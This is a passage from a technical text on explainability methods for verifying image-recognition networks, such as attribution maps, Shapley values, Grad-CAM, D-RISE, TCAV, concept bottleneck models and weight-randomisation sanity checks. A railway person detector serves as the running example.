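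A card also describes only one version of a dataset. If the developers delete blurred images or add a week of recordings in heavy rain, the coverage and proportions change. They should recalculate the entries for every new version and store a checksum, a short code computed from the files, with each card. The assessor can then confirm that the card describes the images used to train the network.

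## Showing which parts of an input a network used

Once the railway developers have trained a detector on their images, they want to know what it responds to. Suppose it draws a box around a woman on a platform, with a score of 0.9. An attribution map colours the photograph to show how much each region contributed to that score. If most of the colour is on the woman, the developers have some reason to trust the detector. If most of it is on the platform edge, the detector may have learned to associate platform edges with people, which won't help it find someone on open track.

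To measure what a region contributes, a program has to compare the image with a version without that region. Every pixel must have a value, so the program has to fill the region with a substitute, called the baseline, which is often plain black. Attribution methods differ in how they get from the baseline to the image and in how much access to the network they need.

### Integrated Gradients

A forward pass computes a network's output from its input. A backward pass then works from the output back to the input and computes the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when a pixel becomes slightly brighter. The gradient by itself is a poor measure of contribution because outputs often level off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input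 of 2, the gradient is zero, although the input accounts for the whole output.

Their method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along the straight path from the baseline x′ to the input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the network's output, xᵢ is one pixel, and α runs from 0 at the baseline x′ to 1 at the image x. With a black baseline, the photograph gradually brightens along the path. The scores of all pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

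The scores for the function F = x₁²x₂ can be worked out by hand. For the input (1, 2) and the baseline (0, 0), the points on the path are (α, 2α). The gradient for x₁ is 2x₁x₂, which is 4α² on the path. Its average is 4/3, and x₁ changes by 1, so x₁ scores 4/3. The gradient for x₂ is x₁², which is α² on the path. Its average is 1/3, and x₂ changes by 2, so x₂ scores 2/3. The two scores add up to 2, which is F(1, 2).

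For a real network, a program replaces the integral with an average over evenly spaced steps. With ten steps, the scores in the example are 1.54 and 0.77, which add up to 2.31 instead of 2. With fifty steps, the total is 2.06. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to bring the total within 5 percent of the correct value, and they advise developers to check the total and add steps if it is off. This check catches only arithmetic errors, so a map can pass it and still depend on a badly chosen baseline.

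### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. The features of the input are the players. In the version that *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) calls Baseline Shapley, v(S) is the network's output when the features in the set S have their actual values and all others have their baseline values. The score of feature i, out of n features, is

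φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. The bracket is what feature i adds when the features in S are already present. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly those features come before i. A Shapley value is therefore the average amount a feature adds, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

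Two features can be added in only two orders. If x₁ is added first in the example, the output stays at F(1, 0) = 0, and adding x₂ then raises it to 2. If x₂ is added first, the output stays at F(0, 2) = 0, and adding x₁ then raises it to 2. Each feature adds 0 in one order and 2 in the other, so both score the average, 1.

Integrated Gradients gave 4/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂ for the same function, input and baseline. It gives x₁ twice as much credit because x₁ occurs twice in the product x₁·x₁·x₂. Shapley values depend only on the outputs when each feature is wholly present or absent. They give the two features equal credit because the output is zero if either is absent. Both calculations are correct. Sundararajan and colleagues compare the two methods on another function, the smaller of two numbers, and say that preferring one result is "somewhat subjective".

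Different attribution methods can each be proved to be the only correct one, because each proof starts from its own assumptions. Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values have three properties: the scores add up to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when its effect grows. Sundararajan and colleagues made a similar argument for Integrated Gradients. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to that argument, and they give four sets of properties that only Integrated Gradients satisfies within a class of methods. An assessor who reads in a safety case that a map is "the unique solution" should ask which properties the developers required and why this safety function needs them.

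Exact Shapley values need an output for each of 2ⁿ combinations of features. With 50 image regions that is about 10¹⁵ forward passes, so programs work with samples. One way is to draw random orderings, each of which takes about n passes. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP instead draws random combinations and fits a linear formula to the outputs, with one coefficient per region. If each combination S has the weight

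(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

where C(n, |S|) is the number of combinations of that size, the coefficients approach the Shapley values. With four regions, a combination of one or three has a weight of 1/4 and a combination of two has 1/8.

SHAP often fills in absent features from other examples, as if the features were independent. In *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), engineers at the train manufacturer Alstom, object to this assumption. They discuss a model that uses nine features to predict whether a passenger takes an express or a local train, and warn that SHAP probably misrepresents such a model when the features are correlated. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are nearly always correlated. An image that combines a person's legs from one scene with the space above them from another resembles nothing in the training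 data, so the network's output for it may mean very little.

### How the baseline changes the map

The example function shows how much the scores depend on the baseline. Its output is zero at all three baselines in the table, so the scores must add up to 2 for each one.

| Baseline | Integrated Gradients for x₁ and x₂ | Shapley values for x₁ and x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 4/3 and 2/3 | 1 and 1 |
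| (1, 0) | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |

A feature that has the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero. With a black baseline, black pixels score zero however much the network depends on them. If the woman on the platform wears a black coat, the map may show her face, her hands and the bright background around the coat, but not the coat. A white baseline would hide a white helmet in the same way.

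Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero and no signal, such as a black image or random noise. Others have used the average of randomly selected images from the dataset. *A New Baseline Assumption of Integated Gradients Based on Shaply value* (2023) describes such advice as based on experience, with little theoretical support.

For a fixed camera, a picture of the same platform without the woman is a realistic baseline, and the detector's score for it should be low. But the platform edge looks the same in both pictures, so the map gives it a score of zero whether or not the detector depends on it. A reviewer checking for that dependence would see no sign of it, even if it existed. Developers should therefore choose a baseline that suits the question, record their choice before they see any maps, and repeat the analysis with at least one other baseline.

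### Grad-CAM and relevance propagation

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoid pixels altogether. Their method works on a late layer of a convolutional network, which is a network that applies the same small filters all over the image. The layer produces a stack of feature maps. Each is a coarse grid of numbers that are high where a certain pattern occurs. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map, y the score for "person" and Z the number of cells in the grid, Grad-CAM computes

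αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The weight αₖ is the average gradient over the grid, so it is large if more of pattern k would raise the score. The program multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results, and replaces negative values with zero (ReLU). Suppose there are two feature maps with weights of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell with values of 4 and 1 gets 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8. A cell with values of 0 and 3 gets 0.5 × 0 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.6, which ReLU changes to 0.

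Grad-CAM takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, and it needs no baseline. In an example from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues, the strongest colours on a picture of a train are on the bogie, the frame that holds the wheels. The drawback is the coarse grid, only 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. A person standing 200 metres away is 36 pixels tall, so if a cell in the railway detector covers 32 by 32 pixels, that person is little more than one cell tall. A person lying down is 8 pixels tall and would share a cell with rails and ballast, so a reviewer could not separate them on the map. Earlier layers may have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that, in one type of network, maps from earlier layers distinguished much less clearly between classes.

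Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and divides it among the neurons in the previous layer according to their contributions. It repeats this layer by layer until each pixel has a score, so producing a map of these scores takes one forward and one backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues show that LRP can give different scores for two networks whose outputs are identical for every input. The maps could therefore change when developers convert a trained network for the train's computer, even if every output stays the same. In a certified product, the developers would then have to explain a difference that has no effect on safety.

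### Covering parts of the image

Some methods need only inputs and outputs. An assessor can use them on a network from a supplier who won't disclose its internals.

LIME divides an image into patches of similar pixels, replaces random selections of patches with the average colour of their surroundings, and records the network's score for each altered image. It then fits a linear formula to these scores, giving more weight to images closer to the original, and uses each patch's coefficient as a measure of its contribution. Kernel SHAP uses the same procedure with different weights.

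Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover the image with random masks. The program makes each mask from a small grid, for example 7 by 7, and switches each cell on or off with equal probability. It enlarges the grid to the size of the image with soft edges and shifts it by a random amount. After running the network on N masked copies of image I, it gives pixel λ the score

S(λ) = 1/(p·N) × Σ f(I ⊙ Mᵢ) × Mᵢ(λ)

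Here f is the network's score, Mᵢ(λ) is 1 if mask Mᵢ leaves pixel λ visible and 0 if it hides it, p is the average of the masks, and ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication. S(λ) is the average score over the copies in which pixel λ is visible.

Unlike Shapley values, RISE scores aren't zero for pixels that have no effect on the output. Suppose a network outputs 0.8 whenever a person's head is visible and 0 otherwise. Pixels on the head score 0.8. A pixel on the ballast far away scores about 0.4, because the head is visible in half the copies. Anyone who calculates what share of a RISE map falls on the person has to subtract this background level first, or the large area of ballast will appear to matter most. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another, and some of the maps were still noisy.

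### Explaining a detector's box

RISE needs a single score, but a detector returns many boxes, each with a position and a class. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (Andres, Martinez-Seras and colleagues, 2024) studies detectors in workspaces that people share with robots, and points out that an explanation must cover both what the detector found and where. This is essential for a train, because the brake software uses the box's position to decide whether a person is on the track.

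D-RISE, by Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, replaces the class score with a measure of similarity. The box to be explained is the target t. For every box j that the detector proposes on a masked copy, the program calculates

s(t, j) = IoU(Lₜ, Lⱼ) × cos(Pₜ, Pⱼ) × Oⱼ

IoU (intersection over union) is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The cosine compares the two lists of class probabilities and is 1 if they have the same proportions. O is the detector's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object of any class, and the program omits it for detectors that don't produce one. Each mask's weight is the highest similarity among all proposals, and the map is the weighted sum of the masks.

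Suppose a mask hides the woman's legs, and the best remaining box covers only her upper half. The IoU is 0.5, the cosine is 0.95 and O is 0.8, so the mask's weight is 0.38. The probability of "person" has hardly changed, so a map based on it alone would assign her legs almost no importance. D-RISE marks them as important because the detector needs them to place the lower edge of the box.

A developer can also supply the target, for example by drawing a box around a person the detector missed, to find which regions brought the detector closest to finding them. Petsiuk and colleagues did this for an overlooked backpack, and the map highlighted the straps, so the network had responded to part of the object. They also trained a detector on images with a coloured dot at one corner of every box around a fire hydrant. When they moved the dot elsewhere, the detector reported hydrants in the background,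 and D-RISE highlighted the dot as the cause.

Random masks work poorly for small objects. In a 1,920-by-1,080-pixel image, each cell of a 16-by-16 grid is about 120 by 68 pixels, much larger than a person at 200 metres, so nearly every mask hides or shows the person together with the surroundings. Florez-Zela (2026), in *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift*, therefore cropped a region three times as wide and high as each pedestrian's bounding box and ran D-RISE on it with 2,000 masks from an 8-by-8 grid. The study tested one unmodified detector, YOLOv8s, on 600 pedestrians, half from each of the driving datasets PIE and JAAD.

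The published figures suggest that cropping changes how the detector responds. In JAAD's low-confidence group, the detector's confidence was at most about 0.16 for every pedestrian in the full image, but its average response on the crops was 0.23, even after multiplication by the IoU. The corresponding figures for PIE were 0.28 and 0.34. A map of the crop therefore explains a somewhat easier detection than the one made in the car. Cropping also removes distant context, so the crops can't show whether a detector depends on it.

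### What each method costs

| Method | Access needed | Passes for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | 20–300 forward and backward |
| Grad-CAM | One layer and its gradients | One forward, part of one backward |
| LRP | All layers | One forward, one backward |
| Exact Shapley values | Inputs and outputs | 2ⁿ forward for n regions |
| Sampled Shapley values | Inputs and outputs | About n forward per ordering |
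| LIME | Inputs and outputs | About 1,000 forward |
| RISE | Inputs and outputs | 4,000–8,000 forward |
| D-RISE | Inputs and outputs | 2,000–5,000 forward |

Petsiuk and colleagues ran D-RISE with 5,000 masks on a single graphics processor. It took about 70 seconds per image for a fast detector and 170 seconds for a slower one, and each run covered all the boxes in an image. At 70 seconds each, the 40,000 railway images would take 32 days. That is feasible before delivery, especially for a sample of the images, but D-RISE is too slow to use in service, where the detector has a tenth of a second per image.

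### Person or platform edge

To use a map in verification, the reviewer has to turn it into a number and set a limit for that number in advance. *Det-LIME* (2026), a study of marine mammal detection, uses two suitable measures: how much of the attribution is inside the object's box, and whether the point of highest attribution is inside it. For the railway detector, the reviewer might select 200 images of people on platforms, mark the platform edge in each, and require that no more than a tenth of the attribution fall on the edge.

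Suppose the average result is 55 percent on the person, 35 percent on the edge and 10 percent elsewhere. The detector has failed the check, but the explanation method may have caused the failure. When Petsiuk and colleagues applied two methods to the same detector, the map's highest point was inside the object's box for 97 percent of detections with D-RISE and only 52 percent with Grad-CAM. A reviewer who saw only the Grad-CAM maps would have suspected that the detector ignored about half of the objects it found.

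The reviewer should therefore test the network itself. If painting ballast over the platform edge lowers the woman's score from 0.9 to 0.3, the detector depends on the edge, and the developers need more images of people on open track. If the score stays at 0.9, the map was probably misleading. Some dependence on surroundings is normal. Petsiuk and colleagues found that a sink detector responded to the taps above the sinks. A sink nearly always has a tap, but people on open track have no platform edge beside them, so a detector that depends on the edge may miss them.

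Engineers also apply attribution to networks that plan a vehicle's path as a series of positions. *TuringPAI* (2026) uses Integrated Gradients on a driving model with seven cameras. In one of the two scenes it shows, the maps highlight the car ahead, a cyclist and a pedestrian. The comparison is only visual. *What Do They See?* (2026) removes one object at a time from 210 scenes and measures how far the planned path moves, to rank the objects instead of producing a heat map.

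Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, tested whether attribution maps can predict bad plans. They used three planners, each with six cameras, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes, a driving dataset. Their method searches for regions that preserve the planned path when everything else is hidden and change it when they are hidden. They measured how concentrated the attribution in each map was overall, within each camera's view and across the cameras, because they expected a planner that relies on very little of its input to be fragile.

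A simple statistical model using these three numbers ranked a plan that led to a collision above a harmless one about 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A collision here means that a planned path crossed an obstacle in a recording, since no vehicle followed the plans. Using the counts and positions of objects in the scene instead gave 55 to 64 percent. The results were just as good on scenes that were not used to fit the model. The 10 percent of plans with the highest predicted error included about 40 percent of the plans in the actual worst 10 percent. Developers could use this ranking to decide which recordings to inspect first, but it is far too weak to be a safety function because it missed most of the worst plans. Computing a single map took 3 to 21 minutes, depending on the planner.

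### What a map leaves open

A map shows where in an image the network found the evidence it used, but not why that evidence mattered. Everyone in the railway dataset wears high-visibility clothing, so a detector that has learned to find yellow jackets would produce maps with nearly all their colour on the person and easily pass the platform-edge check. A detector that responded to the outline of the shoulders, the texture of the cloth or the reflective stripes would produce the same map. Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a Grad-CAM map can locate a cat, but that its low resolution leaves it unclear why the network chose "tiger cat". *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) reviews a user study in which maps helped people recognise which features a network used, but not how those features affected its predictions.

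False alarms raise the same difficulty. TU Dresden's *New project* (2023) introduces a German research project on rail safety with the example of a train that has to distinguish a shadow from a child playing on the tracks. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a child, the map will probably highlight the shadow, but the developers still won't know whether its shape, darkness or position between the rails caused the error.

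Maps also don't show how regions work together. The functions F = x₁²x₂ and G = x₁ + x₂/2 both output 2 at (1, 2), and with a baseline of (0, 0) both have Shapley values of 1 and 1, so their maps are identical. But without x₁, F falls to 0 and G only to 1. If x₁ stands for a person's legs and x₂ for the upper body, a detector like F stops detecting the person as soon as a platform hides the legs, while a detector like G keeps half its score.

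Developers can test whether a detector relies on a particular property of an image by changing only that property. For example, they could recolour people's jackets grey in a few hundred test images and count how many people the detector no longer finds.

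## Explaining networks through human concepts

Recolouring jackets tests a detector in the same terms that engineers use to write requirements, such as "detect a person who is crouching". Ordinary training doesn't force any of the numbers in a network's layers, called activations, to correspond to a word like "crouching". Concept methods search the activations for a concept, which is a property people can name, such as "leg" or "striped". If they find it, engineers can measure how the network's output depends on it.

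### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. TCAV measures how often a concept pushes a network towards a given class. To find out whether the railway detector's "person" score depends on high-visibility clothing, the developers would take these steps.

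1. Collect photographs that show the concept and a set of random photographs. For some concepts, 30 examples were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. Its boundary is a flat surface in the space of activations. The vector v at right angles to this surface, scaled to length 1, points towards the concept.
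4. For each test image x of a person, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the "person" score as a function of them. S(x) is the rate at which the score changes when the activations move slightly towards the concept.
5. Count the share of images for which S(x) is positive. This share is the TCAV score.
6. Repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and test whether the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

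Suppose the layer has two activations and v is (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one image is (0.5, −0.2), then S is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.14, so the concept raises the class score. If the gradient for another is (0.1, −0.3), S is −0.18 and the concept lowers the class score. If S is positive for 150 of 200 images, the TCAV score is 0.75.

The last step is necessary because even two random sets of photographs produce a vector. In one layer of an image classifier, "dotted" scored high for zebras, and the test removed it. Developers can also replace the concept examples with random photographs and check that the real concept scores differently.

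A statistically significant score can still be unimportant. If 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045 and the difference from 0.5 is highly significant, although the concept helps in barely more than half the images. The score also ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that raises every "person" score by only a thousandth gets a perfect 1.

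To test TCAV, Kim and colleagues trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions, some of them wrong. They then removed the captions to measure how much each network had relied on them, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people judged the same networks from attribution maps, they correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

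The railway developers would have to choose their examples carefully. If they compare people in yellow jackets with random landscapes, the vector will point towards "person" as much as towards "jacket", and a high score won't show which of the two the network is sensitive to. Kim and colleagues also describe a relative version that compares two concepts directly. The developers could use it with photographs of the same people in yellow and in grey jackets.

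### Concepts in single filters and channels

Network dissection works in the opposite direction, from a part of the network to a concept. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, summarises the method and a successor, Net2Vec. Dissection takes images in which people have outlined many concepts, marks where one filter responds most strongly, and measures how well these areas overlap with the outlines of each concept. It then names the filter after the concept that overlaps best. Net2Vec uses a weighted combination of filters, since a concept may be spread over several.

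The overlap (IoU) needs a baseline, because if legs cover 4 percent of the pixels, a mask of the whole image already scores 0.04. Schwalbe notes that Net2Vec's published averages for object parts were below 0.05, which such a mask can match. Her improved version did considerably better on body parts. With it, she also found that three networks encoded a body part in much the same way whether the person was near or far. But the smallest people in her images were about a fifth of the image height, or 80 pixels in a 400-pixel image, so this finding doesn't cover someone 36 pixels tall at 200 metres.

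Concept relevance propagation (CRP) identifies the concepts behind a particular output. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) build it on layer-wise relevance propagation in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*. At a chosen layer, CRP keeps only the share of the output score that passes through one channel (the output of a single filter) and traces it back to the pixels. This gives each channel its own map and contribution to the score. To find out what a channel responds to, the analyst looks at the dataset images in which it contributed most. These are more informative than the images with the highest activation, because a channel can be very active without affecting the output.

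An ordinary heatmap for an image of a woodpecker mainly highlighted its head. CRP separated a red spot, black eyes and a dotted texture on the body, and the dots contributed most. For the railway detector, CRP might separate yellow cloth from reflective stripes and the outline of the shoulders.

In *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2022) extended CRP to detectors by starting each explanation from the class score of one box. To check how CRP ranked the channels, they switched off the most relevant ones first and measured how far the score fell. Relevance identified the important channels better than activation did, especially in images with several objects. In one image, a network that outlined a horse relied partly on a "vertical bar" channel that responded to the hurdle. An explanation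 takes seconds but covers only the class score, not the position of the box.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single channel may respond to several unrelated things, so that no name fits it. Sparse autoencoders try to separate them without any labelled concepts. An autoencoder takes a layer's activations x and computes

f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂f + b₂

where f is usually a much longer list of features than x. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to make x̂ close to x while keeping most features at zero. A layer with 1,000 activations might get 16,000 features, of which 50 are active for any one part of an image. Since so few can be active at once, each tends to specialise. People then name a feature by looking at the images that activate it.

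Sparse autoencoders became popular for language models before researchers applied them to images. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested them on CLIP, a network trained on images and text, and used a large user study to build a measure of whether a feature has a single meaning. The features scored much higher on this measure than the original neurons, mainly because of sparsity and the large number of features. Changing features in CLIP also changed what a connected language model wrote about an image, so the features affect behaviour. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that features from another image network, DINOv2, remained competitive on images unlike the training data.

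These results concern general-purpose models, and a pedestrian detector would need its own tests. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats each feature as a hypothesis to test by experiment. The railway developers could use the method to find candidate features to test. If one feature is active on every person in a yellow jacket and never on anyone else, they can set it to zero and count how many people the detector no longer finds.

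### Checking a requirement about partly hidden people

Suppose the railway detector is required to recognise partly hidden people by their limbs. In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) tested a similar rule, "heads and limbs belong to a person", on two already trained detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. The work was part of KI Absicherung, a German project on the safety of pedestrian detection.

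Small linear classifiers, one each for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles, were attached to the detectors' middle layers without changing the detectors. For every pixel, the classifiers give a value a for "body part", and the detector's boxes give a value b for "person". One version of the rule "if body part, then person" has the truth value 1 − a + ab. A leg with a = 0.9 inside a box with b = 0.9 gets 0.91. If no box covers the leg and b is 0.1, the value drops to 0.19 and the monitor raises an alarm, because the detector has found a limb internally but has not reported a person.

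The alarms were moderately good at locating missed people within images. They ranked a wrongly missed pixel above a correct one 83 to 85 percent of the time. For whole images, the figure was only 62 to 63 percent for Mask R-CNN and 67 to 70 percent for EfficientDet. Since 27.7 percent of images counted as faulty, an alarm on every image would catch all the faulty ones and be right 27.7 percent of the time. This gives an F1 score (a combined measure of both rates) of 0.43. The best monitor for Mask R-CNN was only slightly better, at 0.47. One likely reason is that the limb classifiers were weak. Even in Mask R-CNN, their overlap with the true regions was about 0.26 for legs and 0.13 for ankles.

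The rule was more useful for diagnosis. In the images with the worst violations, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden, and Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whom an obstacle visually cut in two. Developers can use these specific findings to plan new recordings.

For the railway check, suppose the developers collect 400 images of people who are within 100 metres and partly hidden, with at least one limb visible. Within that range, a leg is at least 36 pixels long. At 200 metres it would be 18 pixels, smaller than a 32-pixel cell in the detector's late layers, so the limb classifier would probably fail. The images fall into four groups.

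| Limb found in the layer | Person detected | Images | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 300 | Behaviour fits the requirement |
| Yes | No | 30 | Later layers fail to use the limb |
| No | No | 60 | The detector never registered the limb |
| No | Yes | 10 | The detector used something else, or the limb classifier failed |

The rule "a limb implies a person" fails only in the 30 images of the second group, so it holds in 92.5 percent of the images. Yet the detector misses 90 people, or 22.5 percent. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, warn that a network satisfies a rule trivially if it never detects the concept in the rule's first half. The developers should therefore set the acceptance limit for missed people and use the rule to locate the fault.

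The detector may not have used the limbs even in the 300 successes. To test this, the developers can blur the visible limb and, separately, a patch of the same size elsewhere. If the score falls much further when they blur the limb, the detector relied on it.

Dankworth and colleagues search for rule violations instead of waiting for them to occur in test images. They make tiny changes to an image until the network breaks a rule, for example by detecting "red" and "octagonal" but not reporting a stop sign. They also retrained networks on the altered images. One network had learned to rely on coloured rectangles planted in pictures of traffic signs, and retraining raised its F1 score on the original pictures from 0.13 to 0.94. Retraining on conventional attacks, which ignore concepts, gave 0.93, so the rules added little.

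*Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023), an overview of safety methods from the same German project, lists three conditions for a method that produces evidence: it must measure the right thing, be known to work, and be correctly applied. The limb rule meets the first condition reasonably well, but the weak limb classifiers leave the second in doubt. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 15 experts on explanation and certification. Some had hopes for concept-based methods, but most expected explanations to be no more than a helpful addition to certification. Two pointed out that certifiers check whether evidence meets a standard and assume that the evidence is correct. A limb classifier that mistakes signal posts for legs could therefore go unnoticed.

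### Concept bottleneck models

Developers can also build the concepts into the network. In a concept bottleneck model, one part predicts named concepts from the image, and a second part predicts the answer from these concepts alone. A railway detector of this kind would score "head", "arm" and "leg" and derive "person" from the scores. An engineer could read the scores and correct a wrong one to see whether the answer changes.

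The main objection is leakage, which means that the scores can carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the standard test for such models, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Classifiers that received only the human annotations of each photograph, such as the colour of the wing, identified at most 37.5 percent of the birds, while a standard bottleneck model identified 73 percent. The gap is large, although 37.5 percent is not a strict limit, because the annotations are noisy and a network may detect finer detail than they record.

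Some of the information bypassed the scores. A popular variant, the concept embedding model, represents each concept by a list of numbers and also displays a single score for it. It identified 77 percent of the birds, while a classifier that used only the displayed scores identified 70 percent. In another test, blurring the body part that belonged to a concept lowered that concept's score by only 0.034 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Yet the blurring changed the predicted species in 19 percent of cases, and a reader could not have told why from the scores.

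Much of the remaining information came from outside the relevant body part. Limiting each score to patches of 33 by 33 pixels reduced the accuracy a classifier could achieve from the scores from 72 to 43 percent. Many scores for bodies, wings and tails still relied on the bird's head. Every photograph of a species had the same training labels, so the network could predict the labels for other parts from the head, which identifies the species well. This happened much less with separate labels for each photograph. The railway developers could cause the same fault by labelling "leg" as present for every person, including those whose legs are behind a platform. The detector could then learn to infer legs from heads and would fail when only the legs are visible.

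The best defence of leakage is that a list of concepts is rarely complete, so a model may need extra information to be accurate. Saralajew and colleagues accept this, but want developers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting it to the concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) found that reliance on the wrong image region is widespread, and that more varied training data and smaller networks partly reduce it. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, tie each concept to an image region that people can inspect, and report accuracy comparable to standard bottleneck models on medical images. The bird results suggest that such regions still need checking.

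*Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests whether the part of a model that detects concepts and the part that predicts the answer share a private code, by exchanging one of them for its counterpart from another model. If they do share one, accuracy drops sharply. Developers can run this test without labelling any image regions, but they have to train a second model.

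### Concepts that nobody listed

TCAV, rule checks and bottlenecks can test only the concepts an analyst supplies, and the analyst's examples may not represent the intended concept. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first, presumably because CEOs wear pinstriped suits. A "track worker" vector could likewise represent yellow cloth. Sorting unrelated pictures is a quick check on any concept vector.

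The analyst's choice of concepts does little harm when the requirement itself names the concept, as with limbs. It matters more in a search for unknown shortcuts. CRP and sparse autoencoders have an advantage for this search because they rank channels or features without a prepared list of concepts. People still have to name what these methods find, and Achtibat and colleagues describe their own names for the woodpecker's channels as subjective. If two analysts name the same channels independently, they can at least see where they disagree.

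Some of a network's behaviour may not depend on any listed concept. Schwalbe describes measuring the list's completeness by inserting a layer that passes on only the listed concepts and seeing how much performance falls. Suppose the railway detector finds 98 percent of people normally and 90 percent when only "head", "arm", "leg" and "torso" can pass. The developers can then look at the people it no longer finds, who might be sitting in wheelchairs or carrying large umbrellas, and extend the list. But they will find only cases in their test images. A strict bottleneck would miss someone wrapped in a blanket if none of its concepts applied, while a leaky one might detect that person, but its concept scores would not explain how.

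## Testing whether an explanation is correct

Concept scores and attribution maps are estimates, so anyone who uses them as evidence has to know how wrong they can be. Developers can't check them against the true values, because those are unknown. As Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, anyone who knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate their importance. Except for the few explanations that come with a mathematical proof, developers have to rely on indirect tests, each of which catches only certain errors.

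### Randomising the weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that explains the trained network should change if developers replace the weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested maps this way in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output, until the whole network was random. After each layer, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

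Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed when the network's layers were randomized. Maps from Guided Backprop, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same even when every layer was random, as did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM. The unchanged maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. A railway reviewer using Guided Backprop could therefore see a neat outline of a person even when the network can't detect people.

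After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, the Integrated Gradients map of one photograph still showed a recognisable bird, but the signs of the scores had changed. Suppose four pixels score 0.8, −0.6, 0.4 and −0.2 before randomisation and 0.8, 0.6, −0.4 and −0.2 afterwards. The rank correlation is 1 if the signs are ignored and 0.2 if they are included. A map that shows only the size of each score would look the same before and after. The bird remains visible because the method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image itself shows through.

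Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of those labels. For handwritten digits, the Integrated Gradients maps still showed the shape of the digit, so an analyst could have mistaken them for legitimate explanations.

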